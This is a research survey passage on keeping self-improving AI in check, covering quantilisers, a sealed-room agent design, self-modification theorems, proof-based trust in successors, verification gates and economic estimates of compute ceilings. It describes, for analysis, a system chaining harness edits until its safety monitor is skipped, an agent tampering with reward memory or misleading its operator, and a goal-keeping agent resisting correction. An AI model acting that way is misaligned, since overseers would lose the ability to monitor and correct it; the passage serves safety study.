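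Quantilisers may also avoid Armstrong's problem. MIRI points out that building a maximiser can be a good way to satisfice but need not be a good way to quantilise. If engineers would almost never hand their decisions to an open-ended maximiser, the quantiliser will rarely do so either. This is more reassuring for a translation system than for a system that does AI research, because engineers in AI companies routinely write and run powerful optimisers.

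*Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted range would come from. A company has years of records of its engineers' bug fixes, but no record of people safely building a successor that can outdo them at research. MIRI adds that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, which may be true of decisions about training a new model.

The guarantee also assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. If an engineer's actions sometimes have enormous benefits that the utility function leaves out, the quantiliser may filter out those actions and keep the harmful ones. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

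Even where the assumptions hold, optimising less has a drawback. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that it restricts an agent's planning on every task, harmful or not, and is unlikely to be a cost-effective safety measure.

### How the guarantee weakens with each change

Taylor's bound covers one choice, while a self-improving system makes many. Suppose that it modifies itself n times and uses a quantiliser for each change. At each step, the choice makes any given change at most 1/q times as likely as it would be if the engineer were choosing. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so

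P(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) ≤ (1/q)ⁿ × p(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).

If the harm depends on the whole sequence, the bound on harm grows by the same factor. Suppose a sequence chosen by the engineer has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. With q = 0.01, the bound is one in 10,000 after one change and one in 100 after two. After three, it is 100³ × 0.000001 = 1, so the theorem no longer rules anything out.

A contrived example reaches this worst case. The benchmark system makes three changes to its harness, each time choosing the one that speeds it up most. The first shortens its logs, the second makes the safety monitor read only the logs, and the third skips the monitor whenever the logs look clean. Each change is harmless without the others, so a reviewer who looked at one change at a time might approve all three. An engineer would choose each change with a probability of one in 100, and would make all three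 one time in a million. But each change on its own makes up the best 1% of the options at its step, so the quantiliser makes all three every time.

The growth is much slower if each change does its own separate harm, because the harms then add up instead of multiplying. Three such changes with a trusted risk of one in a million each have a combined risk of at most three in 10,000. Designers would have to know whether the harms add up or multiply.

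They could also apply the quantiliser to the whole sequence at once, which keeps the factor at 1/q, but the system would then have to choose all its changes before seeing the result of the first. If it has to choose them one at a time, it can select less strictly each time. To keep the total factor at 100 over three changes, it would choose from the best 22% each time, since 0.01^(1/3) ≈ 0.22. Over 100 changes it would choose from the best 95.5%, which is almost the same as imitating the engineer. Limiting the number of changes therefore helps to preserve the guarantee, even if it doesn't limit the size of each change.

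One of the changes might remove the quantiliser. The bound still covers the decision to remove it, provided the designers counted any harm the successor might do afterwards as harm from that decision. To do so, they would need to know how often trusted engineers make changes with disastrous long-run consequences, and they have no data on this for changes that produce successors more capable than people.

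### Reward that ends when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a deadline with a physical barrier so that a maximiser can reach few resources before time runs out. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the remaining steps all give zero reward.

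Suppose each episode has m steps, numbered from 0 to m − 1, and let r(j) be the reward at step j. At that step the agent maximises

V = E[r(j) + r(j+1) + … + r(m−1)].

The sum excludes rewards from later episodes. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, and by then every reward in the sum has been given. Power outside the room therefore cannot increase the sum, however capable the agent becomes.

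During early episodes, a human mentor sometimes chooses the agent's actions, and the agent learns from the results. Cohen and colleagues prove that, even with its bounded objective, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the mentor steps in less and less often.

The argument has a gap, because the agent has to learn that power outside is useless. The computer stores the operator's reward as a number in memory, and the agent might come to treat that number as its real reward. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later altered the memory. The agent's experience could not rule out this view of its reward, because the stored number would always have matched the operator's reward unless someone had tampered with the memory.

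Cohen and colleagues close the gap by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ units of memory gets a prior weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. Since nothing outside can affect the room while the door is shut, an accurate model can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends. A model in which outside events affect the reward has to keep track of them and should need more memory. The theorem is

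lim(β→0) P(from some episode on, the agent always plans with a benign model) = 1.

A benign model is one whose predicted rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused during the episode.

The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that no information leaves the room while the door is shut. The design blocks every known way for information to travel, but it could not block an unknown one. The true world must also be among the hypotheses that the agent considers, which means the agent needs far too much computation to run. Finally, the proof assumes that every harmful model the evidence doesn't rule out needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer some empirical support for this last assumption, which they present only as a proof of concept. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use grew with the size of the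 environment.

The theorem also doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe. "From some episode on" could mean after ten episodes or ten billion, and the theorem guarantees nothing before then. A later paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), keeps the same room and door and still claims only that the agent is "probably asymptotically unambitious".

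The room also limits the agent's compute to the chips inside it, but it does not limit a successor. The agent could print the code for a new AI system, which the operator could take out of the room and run elsewhere. The theorem does not cover that system. BoMAI gains nothing from making it either dangerous or safe, because its reward depends only on whether the operator finds the code convincing. Cohen and colleagues consider deceptive answers tolerable because people can find the fault and try again. That is reasonable for a flawed argument, but a flawed successor could do serious damage before anyone found the fault.

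### When an agent keeps its goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study agents that can rewrite themselves. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Its choice depends on how it evaluates the future.

A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent does best by switching to a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum value. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 permanently. After that it has no reason to win at chess, and in the worst case it aims only to keep running.

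An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function but plans as though rewriting itself would not change its later behaviour. It is indifferent to rewriting itself, so it may do so by accident and end up with a policy that performs badly.

A "realistic" agent uses its current utility function and also predicts what its rewritten self would do. The value of an action with a rewrite is

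Q = E[u + γV′],

where u is the utility of the next step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. V′ is the value of what the new policy will do afterwards, as judged by the current utility function. A realistic chess player leaves its utility function alone, because an agent satisfied with every outcome would lose games.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it adopts later will also choose the best actions according to its original utility function. An earlier result, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), relied on a rule that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The later theorem does not need that rule, so it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

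This result supports goals staying fixed, which is good only if the designers chose the right goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken utility function. Their theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with its inputs, for example by changing the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened.

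The theorem gives much less protection to a bounded goal, for the same reason that such a goal may not bind a successor. Once the benchmark test is over, every policy is optimal, so the theorem allows the AI to rewrite itself to follow any policy, including one that gathers chips without limit. The theorem best protects goals that never finish, which would also be the most dangerous to get wrong.

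The company could make the system lose utility for every self-modification. Everitt and colleagues note that this would also discourage harmless changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way, and that it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only those. A ban on self-modification would also prevent a system whose job is to improve itself from doing that job.

### Trusting a successor by proof

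Everitt assumes that the realistic agent knows what each rewrite will do. A real system would have to work this out, and the most cautious way is to require a proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber took this approach in designing the "Gödel machine", which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

This becomes difficult when the successor will also act on proofs. A parent system cannot check every proof that a more capable successor will ever find, so it needs a general reason to trust them. If the two use the same axioms, the parent would like to prove, for every statement S, that

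if S is provable, then S is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. A system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove S, then S is true" for a particular S only if it can already prove S. A system that could prove this for every S would therefore prove every S, including the false ones. So the parent cannot use its own axioms to show that those axioms are trustworthy in general, or that a successor relying on them is trustworthy.

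Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the "Löbian obstacle" in the title of a 2013 draft. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes work on it as a search for ways an agent can reason about its successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative.

A parent system can prove that a successor is trustworthy if the successor has suitably weaker axioms than the parent's. Each generation therefore needs weaker axioms than the one before. If people allow only ten generations, the first system can start with axioms strong enough for all ten. An open-ended chain has no such starting point, which is another reason to limit the number of successors.

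Everitt's theorem and the Löbian obstacle are compatible, because an agent may have every reason to build a successor with the same goal and still be unable to prove that it has done so. The obstacle applies only to proof. A system that accepts strong evidence instead can keep improving itself, but it takes some risk with every generation.

### Why no automatic gate is perfect

Moser and colleagues ask whether an outside program could check the changes instead. They define a "gate" as any automatic procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed change. Test suites, reward models (models trained to score outputs) and AI reviewers are all gates. A gate is sound if it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. Either property is easy to get alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts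 everything is complete. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs.

The proof measures a program's quality by a true score, which is 1 if the program stops and outputs 1 on a given input, and 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0. The proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate, which it runs on itself. If the gate accepts, the replacement outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better. If the gate rejects, the replacement outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

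Relaxing the requirement does not help. A procedure that only has to find one improvement among a system's proposals, when one exists, fails for a similar reason. A gate that flips coins and may be wrong up to a third of the time also fails, since another program could work through all the possible coin flips and calculate the more likely verdict. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome replacement harder to build, but the replacement still exists, and a system that sees which of its proposals pass can gradually learn what the gate does.

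Moser and colleagues say that their tools are classical and that the basic theorem is close to Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide non-trivial questions about the behaviour of all programs. Moser and colleagues' contribution is to apply these ideas to self-improvement. Their result is about the worst case, so it does not give the error rate of a real gate on the changes a real system would propose.

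The theorem also doesn't show that safe self-improvement is impossible. Wrongly rejecting a good change only slows progress, so a cautious company could give up completeness and keep soundness. The Gödel machine does this. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of its kind misses infinitely many improvements, but it never accepts a bad change as long as its proof system is sound. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a computable procedure, but it gives no reason to think the person would judge any better.

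Limits on computing remove the impossibility. Suppose the gate tests at most B proposals, gives the system a fixed time to produce each one, and runs each for at most T steps. It can test them all and pick one that scores higher than the current program, if there is one. The troublesome replacement has to run the whole gate inside itself. Because the gate itself runs programs for T steps, this takes more than T steps, so the replacement runs out of time and scores 0.

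A compute limit therefore lets the people in charge give the checker more computing time than the program it checks. This use does not depend on keeping chips away from a dangerous system. The limits can grow from round to round, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

### When the tested score rises and the true score falls

A bounded test guarantees an improvement only in the tested score. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. With ten tasks and a time limit on each, it goes like this:

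| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Tested score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The original program solves every task, but never within the time limit, so none of its solutions count. Each update makes one slow solution fast enough to count and breaks another slow one. The gate accepts each update because the number of counted solutions rises by one, and losing a solution that missed the time limit doesn't lower it.

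The example differs from the score-gaming that experimenters have observed because nothing in it breaks a limit or tries to fool the gate. A system with a bounded goal and a strict compute budget could drift in this way even if both limits worked correctly. The example shows only that drift is possible, and on many real tasks the two scores probably rise together.

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the quick test for each round and occasionally retesting with a larger time budget, which would reveal the lost solutions. They do not establish how fast the drift could grow if a system adapted to the retest schedule. A company that uses its whole compute budget on improvement cannot run these retests, so it should reserve some of the 10,000 chip-hours for them from the start.

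### From idealised agents to trained models

Taylor's bound carries over to trained models better than most of these results, because applying it does not require knowing the model's goals. Suppose a company samples 100 code changes from a model, scores them and runs the one with the highest score. A particular harmful change can run only if it is among the 100, so the probability that it runs is at most 100 times the probability that a single sample produces it. This holds even if the scorer is badly flawed.

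To use the bound, the company has to know how often the model proposes something harmful. It would need about three million samples with no harmful ones to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. The estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use and that the testers recognise harm. If the company trains the next model to imitate the winning samples, that model may propose harmful changes 100 times as often, even before any selection. Another round of selection could then raise the factor to 10,000.

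The practical method closest to Cohen's agent is short-horizon training, in which developers do not update the model on anything that happens after a set time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that Farquhar and colleagues combined this with feedback on whether an overseer approved of each step. The combination can prevent language-model agents from learning multi-step strategies that exploit the reward, including on a programming task. This supports the idea of limiting what a system gains from long plans, but developers cannot be sure that a model trained with a short horizon acquires aims with the same horizon.

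Everitt's theorem is harder to apply because it assumes an agent that understands how a rewrite would change its later behaviour. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviewed studies of how well language models can describe and predict themselves, and found no evidence that current models have the complete access to their own workings that the theory of self-modification requires. A model without that access might change its goals without foreseeing the change, much as Everitt's ignorant agent does. It might still resist correction, but the theorem would not explain why.

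The gate theorems describe current practice more closely. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers of self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests, and some rely entirely on external benchmarks. These systems are therefore in the bounded case, where a gate can be reliable about the tested score while the true score drifts. How far the true score can drift depends on the quality of the test. Chen and colleagues rank checks by strength, from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of itself, and find that stronger checks go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. Self-training works well in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and less well where it cannot. A company can check whether a successor scores 90% on a test far more easily than whether it is safe to run.

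## Economic estimates of how far software can improve on fixed hardware

A company can count the chips a successor AI runs on even if it cannot tell whether the successor is safe. How much protection a limit on chips gives depends on how much they contribute to research. A limit would nearly halt self-improvement if almost every advance needs more chips, but would barely slow it if good ideas can take their place. Economists have tried to work out which is closer to the truth by treating AI research as a production process, with compute and researchers as inputs and better algorithms as the output.

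### When researchers can stand in for chips

The usual starting point is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

F is research effort, K is compute, L is research labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula does not work at σ = 1, where F = √(K × L) replaces it. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so adding more of one soon stops helping unless the other also increases. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

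Suppose a ceiling holds compute fixed while AI multiplies research labour by 100. Let both inputs start at 1. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and

F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98,

so a hundred times the labour only doubles the pace of research. Other elasticities give very different answers:

| Elasticity σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour could give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
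| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

A company that multiplied both inputs by 100 would do research 100 times as fast at any of these elasticities. Holding the number of chips fixed therefore removes nearly all of the speed-up at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 70% of it at 2. The speed-up can still be large when the inputs are complements. At 0.8, research can go up to 16 times as fast before the shortage of chips prevents further gains.

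The weights matter as much as the elasticity. If compute had a weight of 0.1 and labour 0.9, the same hundredfold increase at σ = 0.5 would raise the pace about ninefold. The table also assumes that twice the research effort gives twice the progress, but researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. If progress grew only with the square root of effort, the 30 in the last row would fall to between five and six.

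Low elasticities imply that today's staffing is close to the point where extra researchers stop helping. At an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour to a hundredth would make research about 50 times slower, but multiplying it by 100 would only double the pace. Hiring decisions may partly explain this apparent coincidence, since companies stop hiring roughly when another researcher is no longer worth the salary.

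Reasoning about how research works does not settle how well research skill can substitute for compute. A better researcher can answer the same question with a smaller experiment, or avoid running bad experiments. But someone eventually has to test the idea, and the test may need a lot of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which wrote that it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Epoch thought complements were common enough elsewhere in the economy that people should give some weight to the possibility that compute and research labor are complements too.

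### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity from data. They used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which came to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on the companies' own choices. If the price of compute halves relative to wages and companies respond by using more than twice as much compute per employee, the two are substitutes. If they respond with less than twice as much, the two are complements. The equation is

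ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage/price of compute) + constant.

The estimated elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when calculated by simulation. At that elasticity, halving the relative price of compute is associated with about six times as much compute per employee.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. They did this because researchers at a leading company may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as its best one, and those models have been growing. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. Elasticity can't be negative in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

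The two versions differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of an experiment rose. For example, if operations become ten times cheaper while the largest training runs become 100 times larger, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much as before. Over the decade, wages fell as a share of the companies' spending. If compute is priced by the operation, it was getting cheaper and the companies were switching towards it, as they would if compute and labour were substitutes. If it is priced by the experiment, it was getting more expensive and the companies kept paying for it, as they would if the two were complements.

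Sampling error does not explain the disagreement, because the estimates would still differ if each moved toward the other by twice the larger of its standard errors. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. They report that their robustness checks do not qualitatively change the results, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the finding from substitutes to complements.

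The data on compute are also rough. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A ratio that was wrong by the same amount every year would not change the estimated elasticity, but a ratio that drifted over the years would. The second version is especially sensitive to such drift, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, which is one of its two inputs. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

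### Whether each improvement pays for the next

Even if AI researchers can substitute for chips, self-improvement may still slow down because ideas get harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a condition for this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI already does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress slows if those researchers take longer to produce the next doubling than the last one took.

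The answer depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If there is no duplicated work, the growth rate of efficiency A is proportional to

A^(1 − 1/r).

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With r = 2, the next takes about eight and a half months and the one after that six months. With r = 1, every doubling takes a year. With r = 0.5, the next takes two years and the one after that four. When r is above 1, progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call "self-sustaining acceleration."

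The condition assumes that the AI researchers never run short of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, research effort on fixed chips has an upper limit, so an r above 1 is no longer enough. Progress could then accelerate forever only if each discovery made the next one easier. In that case, people could have set off the same acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

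Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets his own estimate of r beside those of Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill:

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the compute needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
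| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times by domain | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. All the estimates come from periods when people did the research and both staff and chips were increasing, so applying them to fixed hardware is extrapolation.

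Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, thinks a single r leaves out a second condition. The usual models imply that enough first-year computer-science students could replace the best researcher in the field. He therefore separates efficiency, the research output from each unit of compute on tasks that AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks with no additional AI researchers, so progress on fixed hardware would stall even if AI could do every research task.

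He estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability. For efficiency, he divides its yearly logarithmic growth by that of research staff and gets 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time, and gets 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this percentage is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence.

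Whether a draw accelerated depended strongly on its rate of efficiency growth. None of the fifth with the slowest growth accelerated, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. He acknowledges that it leaves out compute for experiments and training, which a ceiling would restrict most if Whitfill and Wu's second version is right. He also measures past research inputs by staff alone, while Cunningham and colleagues include chips and assume that total inputs have tripled each year. With their figure, Tadepalli's efficiency return would be 0.92/1.10, or about 0.84, and self-improvement on fixed chips would slow down instead of speeding up.

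### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that AI has already taken over the research. They ask how much a slightly better model speeds up the work of making the next one, and they find that progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that scale the last term is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle term therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make research about 15% more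 productive.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether it does. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity benefit. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point over that period was probably lower, but they also think it has been rising.

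The calculation has no error range, and its conclusion is easy to overturn. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one of the listed estimates has it, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which 9% would exceed. A change in the other direction is just as easy to justify. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing that much faster, the return to research is lower.

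An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise in the return. Anthropic's staff later told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If both surveys were accurate and comparable, the productivity gain tripled between them. The return would then have passed 15% a point if the newer model had gained fewer than about seven points. Neither survey is strong evidence, but checking a threshold that depends on the latest point requires better data than an average since early 2025.

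The futurist Ramez Naam, in an essay on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, was much more sceptical. He estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply less than twice as strong. Part of his case is that AI models do worse at research inside companies than benchmarks suggest. Without human intervention, OpenAI's models completed only 86% of internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, whereas benchmark trends would have suggested about four hours. That length was much the same in July as over the first seven months of the year.

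Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, and that he may be underestimating AI as other forecasters have. His evidence fits a loop that still depends on people at many points. It is weaker evidence about a fully automated loop, because companies are working hardest to automate the tasks on which agents need help.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the only one of these estimates that measures an actual acceleration at a leading company. It estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that accounts for noise in the benchmark trend but not for the uncertainty from Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic also did not hold its hardware fixed. The speed-up does not show that the acceleration sustains itself, because a tool that sped up research once and then stopped improving would produce the same jump.

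Estimating how far software can improve on fixed hardware requires separating software gains from gains due to growing compute. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounted for 46% of the growth in time horizons. If the same share applied to Anthropic's benchmark scores, and compute contributed as much as before, software's contribution must have grown about threefold, from 0.46 to 1.36. If labour and compute had equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour could at most double that contribution. The threefold growth is therefore some evidence against the tightest compute bottlenecks, but not strong evidence, because the 46% comes from a different measure and could be anywhere from 31% to 71%.

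### How fast a fixed ceiling erodes

A limit on chips can become much less effective even if progress never accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year for pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), and 3.5-fold or 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model. If 3-fold is the ordinary pace, research going 1.6 times as fast would give 6-fold growth a year, and research going 2.5 times as fast would give about 16-fold. Both speed-ups are within METR's interval for Anthropic.

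In the running example, the company allows its system 10,000 chip-hours. If it never changes that number, this is what the allowance is worth two years later, in chip-hours at the original efficiency:

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after two years | What 10,000 chip-hours are worth | Time that halving the ceiling buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 90,000 | 7.6 months |
| 6 times | 36 times | 360,000 | 4.6 months |
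| 16 times | 256 times | 2,560,000 | 3 months |

At the slowest of these rates, the company would have to cut the allowance by two-thirds every year to keep it equally restrictive. A legal ceiling written as a fixed number of operations also becomes less restrictive as software improves.

In the relation that Cunningham and colleagues use, a model's intelligence grows more slowly than its efficiency. A ninefold gain in efficiency adds about 14 points on the Epoch index, a 36-fold gain adds about 23, and a 256-fold gain adds about 36. Fourteen points is nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The relation comes from models that improved by using more compute, so it applies here only if better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

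The uncertainty is large even without accounting for how much AI will speed up research. Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth runs from about 1.5 to 7.5 times a year, which compounds to between 2 and 57 times over two years. His figures mainly measure efficiency in running a model at a given level of performance, whereas most of Cunningham's listed figures measure efficiency in reaching that level. A ceiling on chip-hours covers both, but the efficiency gains need not be equal.

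Slowing progress is still useful. METR's time horizon doubled every 131 days after 2023. If software accounted for 46% of that growth, freezing only training compute would lengthen the doubling time to about 285 days. After two years, the horizon would be 6 times as long instead of 48 times.

The effect of a compute ceiling also depends on which companies it covers. A single company with a ceiling can use algorithms that its competitors discovered on much larger clusters, so its ceiling becomes less restrictive as fast as the whole field improves its algorithms. Those discoveries would probably come more slowly if every company had a ceiling.

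### Algorithms that need scale

The size of the slowdown depends on whether researchers can find good algorithms with small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article by Henry Josephson for Epoch AI, calls this a crux of the debate. If improvements found on small models carry over to large ones, a company can do most of its research with little compute, but if they show up only at a large scale, a compute ceiling blocks the experiments that would have revealed them.

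Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence for the second possibility from work by Hans Gundlach and others. Pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Over two years, the gains would be about 6-fold at the largest scale and 2-fold at small scale. A project with a low ceiling would therefore fall further behind the frontier each year, and the erosion figures would be too high for it.

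An extreme case shows what this could mean. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the compute for training, and suppose that capability is

C = min(A, T) × T.

With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the better algorithms need more compute to be useful. In this case, a compute ceiling would slow self-improvement and then stop it. But if someone later lifted the ceiling, the unused algorithms would start to work at once. Raising T from 10 to 20 would double capability with the old algorithms, since A = 10 would then be the limit, and quadruple it with the new ones.

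Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why the past may be a poor guide. Because companies expected to have more chips every year, they may have found algorithms that work best at large scale, and they had little reason to look for ones that suit a fixed supply. A system told to improve itself under a ceiling would have good reason to look for these, as many academic laboratories already do because they cannot afford more chips. The slowdown could therefore be largest just after the ceiling takes effect and fade as research adapts.

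Some gains are limited regardless of scale. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double its speed. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit when AI can improve only some of the steps in a process. Cunningham and colleagues expect limits like these to produce "growth spurts", in which agents quickly use up the easy improvements. METR saw a similar pattern when agents working to speed up the training of a small language model gained little after the first few thousand dollars of spending.

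### When a cap rules out runaway growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when limits on resources can rule out the most extreme outcome, in which capability grows without bound in a finite time. Let I be capability, and suppose it grows at a rate of at least

dI/dt = a × I^p.

If p is above 1, capability becomes infinite no later than

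T = I(0)^(1 − p) / (a(p − 1)).

With I(0) = 1 and a = 0.5 per year, that happens within two years if p = 2 and within four if p = 1.5. It never happens if a stays bounded and growth is never faster than this formula with p at 1 or below.

A cap on resources helps by putting an upper limit on the rate of improvement. Suppose that a data centre's power supply, memory and network together allow at most g(I) units of improvement a year when capability is I. The time to reach infinite capability is then at least

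∫ dI/g(I), taken from the present level upwards.

If this integral is infinite, runaway growth is impossible. In the simplest case, capability can rise by no more than a fixed amount each year, such as ten units, so it grows at most linearly. Jafari and colleagues treat power caps, throttling and evaluation gates as ways for an operator to keep the integral infinite. They propose estimating p from logs of power use and benchmark scores, and shutting a system down automatically if p crosses a threshold.

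A cap on power is hard to turn into a cap on improvement. A ten-megawatt cap limits how many operations the chips can do, but better algorithms get more improvement out of each operation, so g(I) rises as the system improves. To complete the proof, an operator has to limit g(I) as well. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which sets a physical limit of a kind, but today's chips use so much more than that minimum that they leave a great deal of room for improvement.

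Ruling out infinite growth also provides little assurance. The framework correctly classifies growth at p = 1 as not runaway, but if capability doubles every year, it is about 1,000 times higher after ten years.

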